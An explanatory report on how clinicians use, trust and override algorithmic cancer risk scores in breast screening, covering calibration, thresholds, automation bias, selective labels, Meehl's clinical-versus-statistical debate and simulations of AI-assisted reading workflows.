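# How clinicians use and override algorithmic cancer risk scores in screening

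## Cancer risk scores and the screening decisions they feed

A cancer risk score is a number that software computes from a medical image or health record to rank people by their chance of cancer or to estimate that chance. Screening programmes use these scores to decide how many radiologists should look at an examination, and clinics use them to decide who needs a further test. In nearly all of these services, a clinician makes the final decision and may override the score by going against it. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes take the same kind of X-ray, the mammogram, of very many healthy women, store each radiologist's conclusions, and can learn from cancer registries who turned out to have cancer.

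### Three questions a score can answer

Some scores are used to judge whether cancer is visible on the current image. Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical and used in many of the studies, searches a mammogram for calcium specks and soft-tissue lesions, rates each suspicious region, and combines the ratings into one score for the whole examination. If the score is high and the woman has further tests, a biopsy can show fairly quickly whether she has cancer.

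Other scores can estimate from the mammogram alone how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within one, two, five or even ten years, according to DenseBreast-info, an American education site on breast density. The software draws on density and on tissue patterns too subtle for a human reader. A woman with a normal mammogram can still have a high score, which clinicians use to decide whether to offer additional screening, usually magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). There is no settled threshold for offering it. One American guideline lets women with a five-year risk of 1.7% or more consider MRI, and nearly every woman over 58 could meet that threshold.

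In general practice, tools such as the British QCancer use a patient's age, symptoms and medical history to estimate her likelihood of cancer as a percentage. She has come with a complaint, so her starting risk differs from that of a healthy woman who has accepted a screening invitation.

Detecting cancer and predicting it overlap somewhat. DenseBreast-info cites retrospective studies in which detection software flagged 27% to 58% of cancers that later caused symptoms, on mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. Some of those tumours were already visible, while others had yet to develop.

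### One mammogram, from two readers to a biopsy

Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists assess the same examination. BreastScreen Norway invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) describe its reading process in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Each radiologist independently rates each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). Half of these readings take 25 seconds or less. If both readers rate both breasts 1, the woman's next appointment is at the next screening round. A rating of 2 or more from either reader flags the examination for a consensus meeting, where two or sometimes three radiologists review it together and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

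Of every 1,000 women screened in Norway in 2024, about 72 went to the consensus meeting, 32 were recalled and 6 had cancer. Radiologists at the meeting thus dropped more than half of the flags, and they were already overruling flags on a large scale with or without software. The pattern is similar elsewhere. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviewed two years of such meetings at one British unit. Radiologists there recalled 312 of the 815 women on whom the readers disagreed, and 40 of the 312 had cancer. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that first readers in the English programme wanted to recall 9.57% of women attending for the first time, and that the final figure after arbitration was 7.52%.

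Dropping a flag occasionally means missing a cancer. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a Dutch study, reports two flags that were dropped at consensus and turned out to be cancer within the following two years, compared with 210 cancers that the screening found.

A woman who is recalled has more imaging first. At the Swedish hospital group in *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, she has additional X-ray views and ultrasound, then a needle sample of cells or tissue, which a laboratory examines for cancer.

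Some women are diagnosed with cancer after a negative screening result but before their next appointment. The number of these interval cancers is the main check on what a programme misses, but it is imperfect because it includes tumours that grew after the screen as well as those that both readers overlooked.

In the United States, a single radiologist typically reads the mammogram and decides alone whether to recall the patient. About 10–12% of examinations there lead to recall, compared with roughly 3–7% in organised European programmes, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, describe the use of Transpara at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, where the radiologist sees the score as non-binding advice and makes the recall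 decision, with no formal arbitration afterwards. If a European reader wrongly dismisses a high score, a colleague may still flag the case, but a US radiologist reading alone has no such check.

### Why a rank is not a probability

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* explains that ScreenPoint set the boundaries of Transpara's ten-point scale so that each score from 1 to 10 holds about a tenth of normal examinations. Almost every examination in a screening population is normal, so a score of 10 places a mammogram in the most suspicious tenth but does not make cancer likely. If 6 of 1,000 women have a cancer that screening can find, about 100 of the 1,000 will score 10, and even if that group includes all 6, about 94 of the women in it have no such cancer.

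Published descriptions do not always distinguish a score that ranks exams from one that gives the probability of cancer. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* presents the same ten-point score as the overall probability of cancer, and uses "calibrated" to mean that the ten groups are about equal in size.

In statistics, calibration means agreement between the estimated risk and what happens. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that if a score is calibrated in the useful sense, 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have or develop the disease. They distinguish this from discrimination, the tendency of people with the disease to get higher scores than people without it. Researchers usually summarise discrimination as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with cancer scores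 higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A score can rank patients well by risk and still misestimate how high their risk is. Van Calster and colleagues give an example from heart disease, where researchers tested two ten-year risk calculators on two million British patients. The AUCs were almost identical, with a version of the Framingham score slightly ahead at 0.776 to QRISK2's 0.771. But the Framingham score overestimated risk, and at the customary 20% cut-off it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

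A score's risk estimates can be inaccurate if the disease is rarer where doctors use the score than where its developers built it, or if referral habits change. A model that fits too closely to a small data set will also give estimates that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

The American version of Transpara assigns mammograms a raw score of 1 to 98 and sorts them into three labels. The vendor says to expect 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations labelled "low", 4 per 1,000 labelled "intermediate" and 167 per 1,000 labelled "elevated". In Ambinder and colleagues' study, radiologists found 0.6, 10.4 and 136 per 1,000 among 19,287 women with no earlier breast surgery and no biopsy marker. Cancer rates still rose from each label to the next, but the rates for the two lower labels were more than twice the vendor's figures.

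The difference between groups of patients was larger. Among those 19,287 women, cancer was present in 13.6% of examinations labeled "elevated", but in only 5.5% of those where the woman had had breast surgery and 4.9% where she had a biopsy clip. The last two percentages are imprecise because they are based on nine and eight cancers, but their difference from 13.6% is too large to attribute to chance. A radiologist therefore has a reason to discount an "elevated" label somewhat when a woman has a surgical scar.

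### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A score affects screening only once someone sets a threshold, the value at which the workflow changes. Three measures describe the consequences, and they can be calculated from the Norwegian figures for 2017–2021 in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*. The recall rate was 3.3%, and of every 1,000 examinations, 6.2 led to a cancer diagnosis at screening and 1.8 preceded an interval cancer. Per 10,000 examinations, that is 330 recalls, 62 cancers found and 18 missed, counting every interval cancer as a miss.

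- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches: 62 of 80, or 77.5%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme leaves alone. There are 9,920 such women and 268 of them got a needless recall, so specificity is 9,652 of 9,920, or 97.3%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) of recall is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 62 of 330, or about 19%.

Positive predictive value (PPV) depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the number of cancers halves while the readers stay equally accurate, PPV drops to about 10%. This is why even an excellent score produces mostly false alarms in screening, and why clinicians who use one get used to seeing high scores for healthy women.

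Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial product Vara on old Norwegian mammograms that two radiologists had already read, and counted the cancers above various thresholds. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

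| Examinations flagged | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Flagged examinations with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% | 39% |
| Top 2% | 76.1% | 14.6% | 24% |
| Top 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% | 17% |
| Top 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% | 6% |

Widening the net from 1% to 2% costs about 12 extra flags for each additional cancer. Going from 3% to 10% costs about 70.

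The column on screen-detected cancers shows agreement with the radiologists, who had found all of those cancers without help. Any gain would have to come from the interval cancers. Both radiologists had marked 226 of the 344 interval cancers in the top 3% as negative. A flag would have helped those women only if the tumour was already detectable and someone had trusted the flag over two negative readings.

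A programme could use low scores to decide which examinations to leave unread. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers. Leaving these examinations unread would have greatly reduced the number of readings and lowered sensitivity slightly, from 76.7% to 75.3%. However, the 107 cancers were not all borderline cases, since both radiologists had given 12 of them a mark of 3 or higher.

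False alarms also use up the time that software saves. In their workload study, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind estimate that replacing one of the two Norwegian readers with software would free about 3.3 years of full-time radiologist work annually across the country. If the recall rate also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessing the additional women would take about 4.6 years of such work annually.

### Where a score enters, and where a clinician can overrule it

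In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found software in three broad roles: sorting examinations, voting as a reader, and annotating the image. This report adds safety-net alerts and follow-up decisions, and splits sorting by whether the software can close a case by itself, which gives the following roles.

| Where the score enters | What it does | Where a clinician can overrule it |
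|---|---|---|
| Before reading (triage) | Sends low-scoring examinations to one reader and high-scoring ones to two | At the reading, since a radiologist still sees every image |
| On the screen during reading | Shows the radiologist marks and a score | At the reading; the score has no effect unless the reader acts on it |
| As an independent reader | Casts one of the two votes in double reading | At the consensus meeting or through an arbitrating radiologist |
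| After reading (safety net) | Raises an alert when readers have passed a high-scoring examination as normal | When a radiologist reviews the alert and lets the normal result stand |
| In confident cases only (decision referral) | Settles the lowest scores, and in some versions the highest, and leaves the rest to radiologists | Only in the middle band, unless the programme adds a check |
| After a normal screen (follow-up) | Selects people for extra imaging or closer surveillance | When a clinician orders or declines the extra test |

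Real workflows mix these. The Swedish randomised trial MASAI, for instance, combined triage with on-screen marks and let no examination go unread.

Clinicians have the least power to overrule the software under decision referral. In the Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues, which Sossavi and colleagues include, the software clears every examination with a score below 5 and recalls every woman above 9.989, and no radiologist has a say in either. Some designs with an independent reader also remove the human check by recalling a woman if either the software or the single radiologist flags her examination, with no meeting to resolve disagreements. When Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues simulated that rule at a German centre, recall was 25.45%, compared with 13.36% under ordinary reading. The centre already had unusually high recall and the 25.45% figure is an upper limit, but the difference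 gives some idea of how many recalls the consensus meeting prevents.

Official advice is cautious and not quite consistent. The expert group behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests double reading with software support and suggests against single reading with software support, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low in both cases. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's newspaper report *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, new Italian guidelines go further and would let software choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two, though they too advise against replacing the second reader outright.

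Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) write in the European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations, published in *ESR Essentials*, that radiologists may accept or overrule the software's findings in light of all the clinical information and need not explain the choice in their report. A radiologist can therefore dismiss a high score without recording the reason.

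## What counts as an override, and how to tell whether it was right

A clinician can override the score or the rule attached to it. Whether the override was right depends on whether the woman had cancer, which usually nobody knows when the decision is made. The score can be high or low, the clinician can follow or override it, and the woman may or may not have cancer, so there are eight possible cases.

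| Score | Clinician's decision | Woman has cancer | Woman has no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Recalls her | Cancer found | Needless recall; automation bias if the reader would have passed the examination without the score |
| High | Takes no action (dismissal) | Missed cancer; under-reliance | Correct dismissal |
| Low | Recalls her (escalation) | Cancer found despite the score | Needless recall; under-reliance |
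| Low | Takes no action | Missed cancer; automation bias if the reader would have caught it unaided | Correct all-clear |

The two middle rows show the overrides. Under-reliance means rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. Strictly, this includes both escalating needlessly and dismissing a cancer, though dismissing a cancer does far more harm.

Automation bias is harder to place. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes it as over-reliance on automated outputs, even where the person's independent judgement would have been different and correct. Whether a case qualifies therefore depends on what the person would have decided without the software. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give two invented examples from mammography. In one, the software marks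 nothing, and a busy radiologist misses a small spiky-edged mass and signs the examination off as negative. In the other, a radiologist worried by a lesion's edges drops the concern because the software scored it low, and a later biopsy shows invasive cancer. Both women belong in the bottom row, in the same cell as women whose tumours no reader would have spotted.

The number of overrides also depends on what the workflow requires. If a high score only sends the examination to a second reader, and both readers judge it normal, they have followed the workflow but dismissed the score. If one reader dismisses a flag that the consensus meeting later upholds, a study can count one override or none.

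### Why an override rate says so little about quality

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows with a small calculation that the same override rate can produce accuracy anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Suppose software makes 300 yes-or-no recommendations, 200 of them correct, and people override 100. They get all 300 decisions right if they override the 100 wrong recommendations, but only 100 right if they override 100 of the correct ones.

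How often clinicians agree with a risk score therefore doesn't show whether they are using it well. Researchers look for what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Measuring that ability takes a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that such a record can separate when the first opinion and the advice conflict:

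- The clinician was right, the advice was wrong, and the clinician held firm.
- The clinician was right, the advice was wrong, and the clinician gave way (over-reliance).
- The clinician was wrong, the advice was right, and the clinician changed course.
- The clinician was wrong, the advice was right, and the clinician held firm (under-reliance).

When the first opinion and the advice agree, nothing about reliance follows from the final decision. A radiologist who recalls a woman with a high score may have intended to recall her anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into its definition. It writes y<sup>H</sup> for the human recommendation, y<sup>AI</sup> for the software's and a for the final decision, and defines the level of reliance as

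γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>],

the probability that the decision-maker goes with the software, given that the two recommendations differ. A study that shows the score from the start cannot calculate γ, because it has no separate y<sup>H</sup>.

Some screening workflows already record a radiologist's opinion formed before seeing the software's advice. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the software was an additional independent reader, and in the German study PRAIM, a safety-net alert appeared only after a radiologist had called the examination normal. Reader experiments with deliberately wrong advice can also show whether an override was right, since the researchers know the correct answer in every case. Asking for an opinion first makes a study somewhat less realistic, because a radiologist who has already committed to an opinion may treat a score differently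 from a radiologist who sees it on opening the images.

Other studies test whether people with software do better than people without it, and don't measure reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this approach outcome-oriented. Randomised trials of screening workflows also use it. This comparison is probably the more important one for a programme deciding whether to adopt a workflow, but it can't show which overrides the programme should discourage.

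### The patients nobody tests

All of this assumes that we know which women have cancer. For recalled women, further tests show this. When radiologists dismiss a high score, the woman goes home without a biopsy. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome for certain cases (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

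Untested patients can differ greatly from tested ones, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show for cardiology in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models on the heart tracings (ECGs) of emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among tested patients, the models predicted quite well who would need a stent or bypass, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers had to use a substitute outcome, a major cardiac event within 30 days, and the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing. The change of outcome may explain some of the drop, but a merely noisy substitute would normally pull an AUC towards 0.5, not below it.

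Their explanation is that doctors usually test someone with a normal tracing because something else worried them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal tracings are therefore more likely to have disease than people with normal tracings in general, and a model trained on tested patients learns a relationship between tracings and disease that does not hold for untested patients.

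A radiologist who recalls a woman with a low score has probably seen something, perhaps a change since her last mammogram, so the cancer rate among these women will overstate the rate among low-scoring women in general. A radiologist may also have a reason to dismiss a flag, such as older images that show the same harmless-looking lump, so women whose flags are dismissed should have a lower cancer rate than flagged women who are recalled. We can't tell how much lower from the recalled women's results.

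Researchers usually check whether a reader was right to dismiss a high score by waiting for interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen. But a tumour that began after the mammogram makes the dismissal look wrong, and a slow-growing tumour that the reader missed makes it look right if it stays hidden for years. A study with two years of follow-up can therefore rate the same readers as more or less accurate than a study with four.

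Even a biopsy result is partly a judgement. Gitau gives the example of myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The diagnosis requires at least 10% of marrow cells to be of a certain type, but experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. A data set that keeps only the majority's answer hides this disagreement. Breast pathologists also see borderline specimens, but for most overrides in screening, the lack of a biopsy matters much more than disagreement over a biopsy result.

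### Average yield and marginal yield

In an invented example where every woman's outcome is known, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The algorithm flags 500 women, of whom 45 have cancer. Readers recall 200 of the flagged women and find 40 cancers. For simplicity, the example assumes they recall nobody else.

| Group | Women | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and recalled | 200 | 40 | 20% |
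| Flagged and dismissed | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 15 | 0.16% |

The 20% PPV of recall describes only the flagged women whom readers chose to recall, so it doesn't show whether they should have recalled more. Of the 300 flagged women they dismissed, 5 had cancer, or 1 in 60. If the programme is willing to accept one cancer per 20 recalls, recalling all 300 would fall well short of that threshold, even though dismissing them meant missing those 5 cancers.

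The average can hide this. Had the readers recalled all 500 flagged women, they would have found 45 cancers, or 9%. The programme would have met its threshold of one in 20, even though the yield among 300 of those women was far below it. The decision should depend on the marginal yield, the number of cancers among the additional women whom a change of policy would bring in.

Each of the 5 missed cancers is a case of under-reliance by the definitions in the first table, but dismissing those 300 flags was still reasonable by the programme's standard. An override can be wrong for the patient and still be part of a policy the programme would choose again. An audit that looks only at missed cancers will keep finding these wrong overrides, but it can't show whether the policy was reasonable.

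Even so, some of the 300 dismissals may not have been sensible. If 4 of the 5 cancers were among the 60 most suspicious-looking dismissed examinations, recalling those 60 would find one cancer per 15 recalls, which would meet the standard. The standard is also a value judgement, and a programme that accepted 60 recalls to find one cancer would recall all 300.

The share of dismissals that turned out to be right, here 295 of 300 (98.3%), is also a misleading measure of the readers' skill. Most flagged women are healthy, so dismissing 300 flags at random would have been right about 91% of the time. The readers dismissed 5 women who had cancer, compared with about 27 if they had chosen at random, and that difference is better evidence of their skill.

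A real programme would see the 200 recalls and 40 cancers straight away and the 5 missed cancers only later, if at all. It could estimate the marginal yield sooner by comparing decision-makers instead of guessing outcomes, an idea that *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) credits to Lakkaraju and colleagues. Suppose a second team gets a comparable batch of 500 flagged examinations, recalls 260 women and finds 42 cancers. Its 60 extra recalls found 2 extra cancers, which gives a rough estimate that one in 30 of the first team's most doubtful dismissals was a cancer. The estimate assumes that the two batches are alike and that the teams are equally good at telling suspicious from harmless. A programme would also need a great many batches, because with numbers this small, chance variation would be larger than the difference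 between the teams.

### Meehl, Dawes and the broken leg

Psychologists debated whether experts should overrule formulas long before software could read a mammogram. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota asked whether an expert who informally weighs the facts about a person predicts better than a formula or a table of past results that uses the same facts.

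Meehl found about 20 comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies on health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. A clear difference meant something like 60% correct predictions against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, so the comparison favoured them. Their experience made little or no difference, and the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

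Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the other main advocate. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole decisions in Pennsylvania. The first such comparison, in 1928, also examined parole decisions, in Illinois. Grove and Meehl also cite Dawes's earlier work for the finding that formulas do remarkably well even when they give every factor equal weight. If the exact weights matter so little, much of the formula's advantage presumably comes from applying the same ones every time.

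The best-known objection is Meehl's own. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with the 84%. Clinicians who override a score often believe they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include.

Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians' overrides must tend to be wrong. Where clinician and formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and the studies show that they do not. The conclusion is a little strong for the 64 ties, where the overrides must have been right roughly as often as they were wrong. On this account, clinicians believe otherwise because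 they remember the formula's errors that they caught and forget the errors that they introduced. A cast is also an unusually good reason to override a formula, because anyone can verify it and everyone knows that it makes an evening out less likely. Most other reasons are doubtful on both counts.

They also conceded, in a passage people quote less often, that many disagreements involve no special fact, only a clinician weighing the ordinary facts inconsistently. A few good broken-leg overrides could be hard to identify among many of these, and telling clinicians to stop overriding might remove the good ones and leave the inconsistency in place. They tentatively advised setting a high threshold for overriding, but knew of no study that had tested it.

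Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts the record of statistical rules against clinicians but thinks the design of the comparisons largely decided the result. When there are few possible outcomes, both sides have the same data, and performance is scored on averages, a statistical rule is almost by definition the best available method. Radiologists often have other data, such as earlier mammograms or a patient's account of a new lump, but this helps their case less than it might seem, because most of the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's review also had extra information and still did not outperform the statistical rules.

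In Ambinder and colleagues' study, surgical scars made an "elevated" label less alarming. This is close to a broken-leg case because a scar is easy to verify, but a scar doesn't rule out cancer the way a hip cast rules out a trip to the cinema. If the study's rough figure of 5.5% is right, recalling those women would still meet a threshold of one cancer per 20 recalls.

Meehl's arithmetic needs adjusting for screening, because a flag is not a prediction that the woman has cancer. In the invented example, 91% of flagged women are healthy, so readers who dismiss flags will nearly always be right, and counting correct decisions would make them look far better than the algorithm. A fairer comparison gives the readers and the algorithm the same number of recalls. The readers found 40 cancers in the 200 women they picked from the 500. If the 200 women with the highest scores include more than 40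 cancers, following the ranking would have been better. If they include fewer, the readers' overrides were worth making.

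## Retrospective studies: simulated workflows and reviews of disagreement

Researchers can run software over a screening programme's old mammograms, simulate a new rule, and use the stored decisions and diagnoses to count the cancers it would have detected and the recalls it would have led to. This puts no patient at risk, and researchers can test a dozen rules on one archive.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* tests 11 rules on 122,969 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, which software had scored from 1 to 10. Double reading had originally led to recall in 3.2% of examinations and to a cancer diagnosis in 0.61%. If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 5, and two radiologists had read the others as before, reading volume would have halved. Recall would have dropped to 2.6%, and detection would have been almost unchanged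 at 0.60%. If radiologists had read only the examinations with a score of 10, recall would have dropped to 1.2%, but detection would also have dropped, to 0.53%, or 8 fewer detected cancers per 10,000 examinations than with the original double reading.

Rules like these only remove readings, so researchers can work out their effect from the stored decisions if there are many examinations. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports that leaving the lowest-scoring 43.8% of examinations unread would have avoided 31.7% of recalls without missing a cancer. But even if n unread examinations contain no cancer, the true cancer rate among such examinations could be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For 1,000 examinations, that is 3 per 1,000, about half the normal rate in screening. *TRUST* (2026) uses an exact calculation of this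 kind to calculate an upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations.

Researchers have to guess what would have happened when the software could have added a flag or changed a radiologist's mind. The Norwegian study's upper estimate for detection under its first rule, 0.63%, assumes that every interval cancer selected for the consensus meeting would have been diagnosed at screening. Researchers can't tell from the archive whether the radiologists at the meeting would have decided differently if they had seen a score.

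### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a version of decision referral in which the software settles both the lowest and the highest scores. Vara, the company behind the software, paid for the study and employed several of its authors. The simulated workflow had four steps:

1. The software gives each examination a score between 0 and 1.
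2. An examination below the lower threshold counts as normal. In the main version, the researchers set this threshold so that 97% of the cancers in a separate tuning set scored above it.
3. An examination above the upper threshold counts as suspicious. They set this one so that 98% of the normal examinations in the tuning set scored below it.
4. A radiologist reads everything in between, without seeing the score.

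They tested the design on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German sites whose images had not been used to build the software. They weighted the results because cancers were overrepresented in the sample. The last two rows below show other pairs of thresholds.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the software correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
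| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral (97% and 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral (95% and 99%) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral (99% and 95%) | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but the two combined did better than the radiologist alone on both measures. This is possible because the software's mistakes cluster in the middle of its score range. Its AUC was 0.951 on all examinations and 0.982 on those outside the middle band.

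The data include only cancers that screening had found, so interval cancers are missing and two radiologists together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The 89.8% sensitivity therefore means that one radiologist with the software would have found about nine-tenths of the cancers that two radiologists had found together.

The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output, but in the intended product they keep the final say. The software fills in a normal report for a low-scoring examination. It shows a warning about a high-scoring one only if the radiologist has rated it below 3 on BI-RADS, the American scale for reporting mammograms. Correcting the software's errors can only improve on the simulated results, as Leibig and colleagues argue, but dismissing a correct warning reduces the gain, and each warning concerns an examination that the radiologist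 has just judged unsuspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, in which German sites later used a related system in live screening.

### Adding a measure of uncertainty

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave the software a second output, an estimate of how uncertain its prediction is. They used data from 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The data included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The researchers chose their thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

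If the uncertainty of an examination is above its threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual, whatever the score. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, whether the woman is recalled depends only on the score. The researchers looked for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without lowering detection or raising recall.

They tried eight measures of uncertainty, and the best was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is normally

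−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and approaches 0 as p nears 0 or 100%. So the rule is probably closer to Leibig's than it first appears, since both send middling cases to radiologists. The published examples place the uncertainty threshold somewhere between 0.57, which counted as certain, and 0.86, which didn't.

Under this rule, radiologists would have read 61.9% of examinations and the software would have decided the other 38.1%. The hybrid would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 under double reading. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that software reading everything alone would have needed 52.8 recalls per 1,000 to match the radiologists' detection rate. It also reports that a simpler hybrid, which ignored uncertainty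 and sent only the highest scores to radiologists, would have left them 91.1% of the reading. This simpler hybrid is a slightly weak baseline, because Leibig's pair of thresholds would have been a stronger one.

On the examinations with low uncertainty, the software found 85.4% of cancers and double reading found 88.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published rates imply fewer than 80 cancers in this group, which is too few to rule out a real shortfall.

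The simulated workflow would have missed only one cancer found at screening. The first radiologist had seen nothing suspicious in the 52-year-old woman's mammogram, the second had rated it 4, and arbitration led to recall. She had calcifications that turned out to be ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. The software gave her a score of 30 with low uncertainty. Two women with invasive cancers scored 40 and 44, and the software alone would not have recalled them, but radiologists would have read their mammograms because the scores had high uncertainty.

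No clinician could override the software for the 38.1%. Of the women recalled, 19% would have been recalled before any radiologist looked at their mammograms. In a passage quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, the researchers suggest an alternative in which the software decides alone only when the score is low and the certainty is high. Radiologists would then approve every recall, but nobody would check the mammograms that the software cleared with high certainty.

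### What happens if the software sways the reader

Neither simulation accounts for how a radiologist might react to a score. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, modelled such reactions using 149,105 screening examinations from Victoria, Australia, and software they had developed. They first assumed that the software did not influence readers.

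| Workflow | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings | Arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third to arbitrate | 79.8% | 96.0% | baseline | baseline |
| Software replaces one of the two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% | +11.6% |
| Software settles the highest and lowest scores | 81.7% | 96.6% | −80.7% | −67.9% |
| Triage: two readers for the top tenth of scores, one for the rest | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% | −77% |

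When software replaces a reader, it disagrees with the remaining reader on some examinations that never went to arbitration, so the researchers had to simulate the arbiter's decisions. They drew these decisions at random to match the rates of real arbiters in Victoria, who had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer whose cases reached them and cleared 56.3% of the women without it. This may overstate the software's performance, because a radiologist had flagged every examination the real arbiters saw, and they might recall a smaller share of women whose cancers only the software had flagged.

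Next, the researchers had readers switch to the software's side in up to half of all disagreements. In one version readers switched only when the software was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third regardless of who was right. Let A be the number of disagreements in which the software is right and B the number in which the reader is right. If readers switch with probability p<sub>+</sub> in the first group and p<sub>−</sub> in the second, the number of correct decisions changes by

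p<sub>+</sub>A − p<sub>−</sub>B.

If readers are just as likely to switch when the software is wrong as when it is right, p is the same in both groups and the change is p(A − B). Switching then helps whenever the software is right in more of the disagreements than the reader is.

For a radiologist reading alone, sensitivity was 67.3% without any influence from the software. It rose to 74.6% if the reader accepted half of the software's correct advice and fell to about 62.6% if the reader accepted half of its wrong advice. If the reader switched whether or not the advice was correct, sensitivity moved towards the software's own 75.0%.

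The assumption affected triage most, because the software can influence every reader. Triage matched ordinary double reading if readers accepted 15% of the correct advice. If they accepted 50%, its sensitivity was about 83%, which is 3.4 percentage points above double reading. If readers instead accepted half of the wrong advice, sensitivity fell to about 73%. The images and thresholds were the same in both cases, and the ten-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst workflows in the table.

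When software replaced a reader, only the arbiter could see its output, which limited both the benefit and the harm. The arbiter could defer to the software in roughly 30% of disagreements, even if the software was wrong in all of them, before sensitivity fell below that of double reading.

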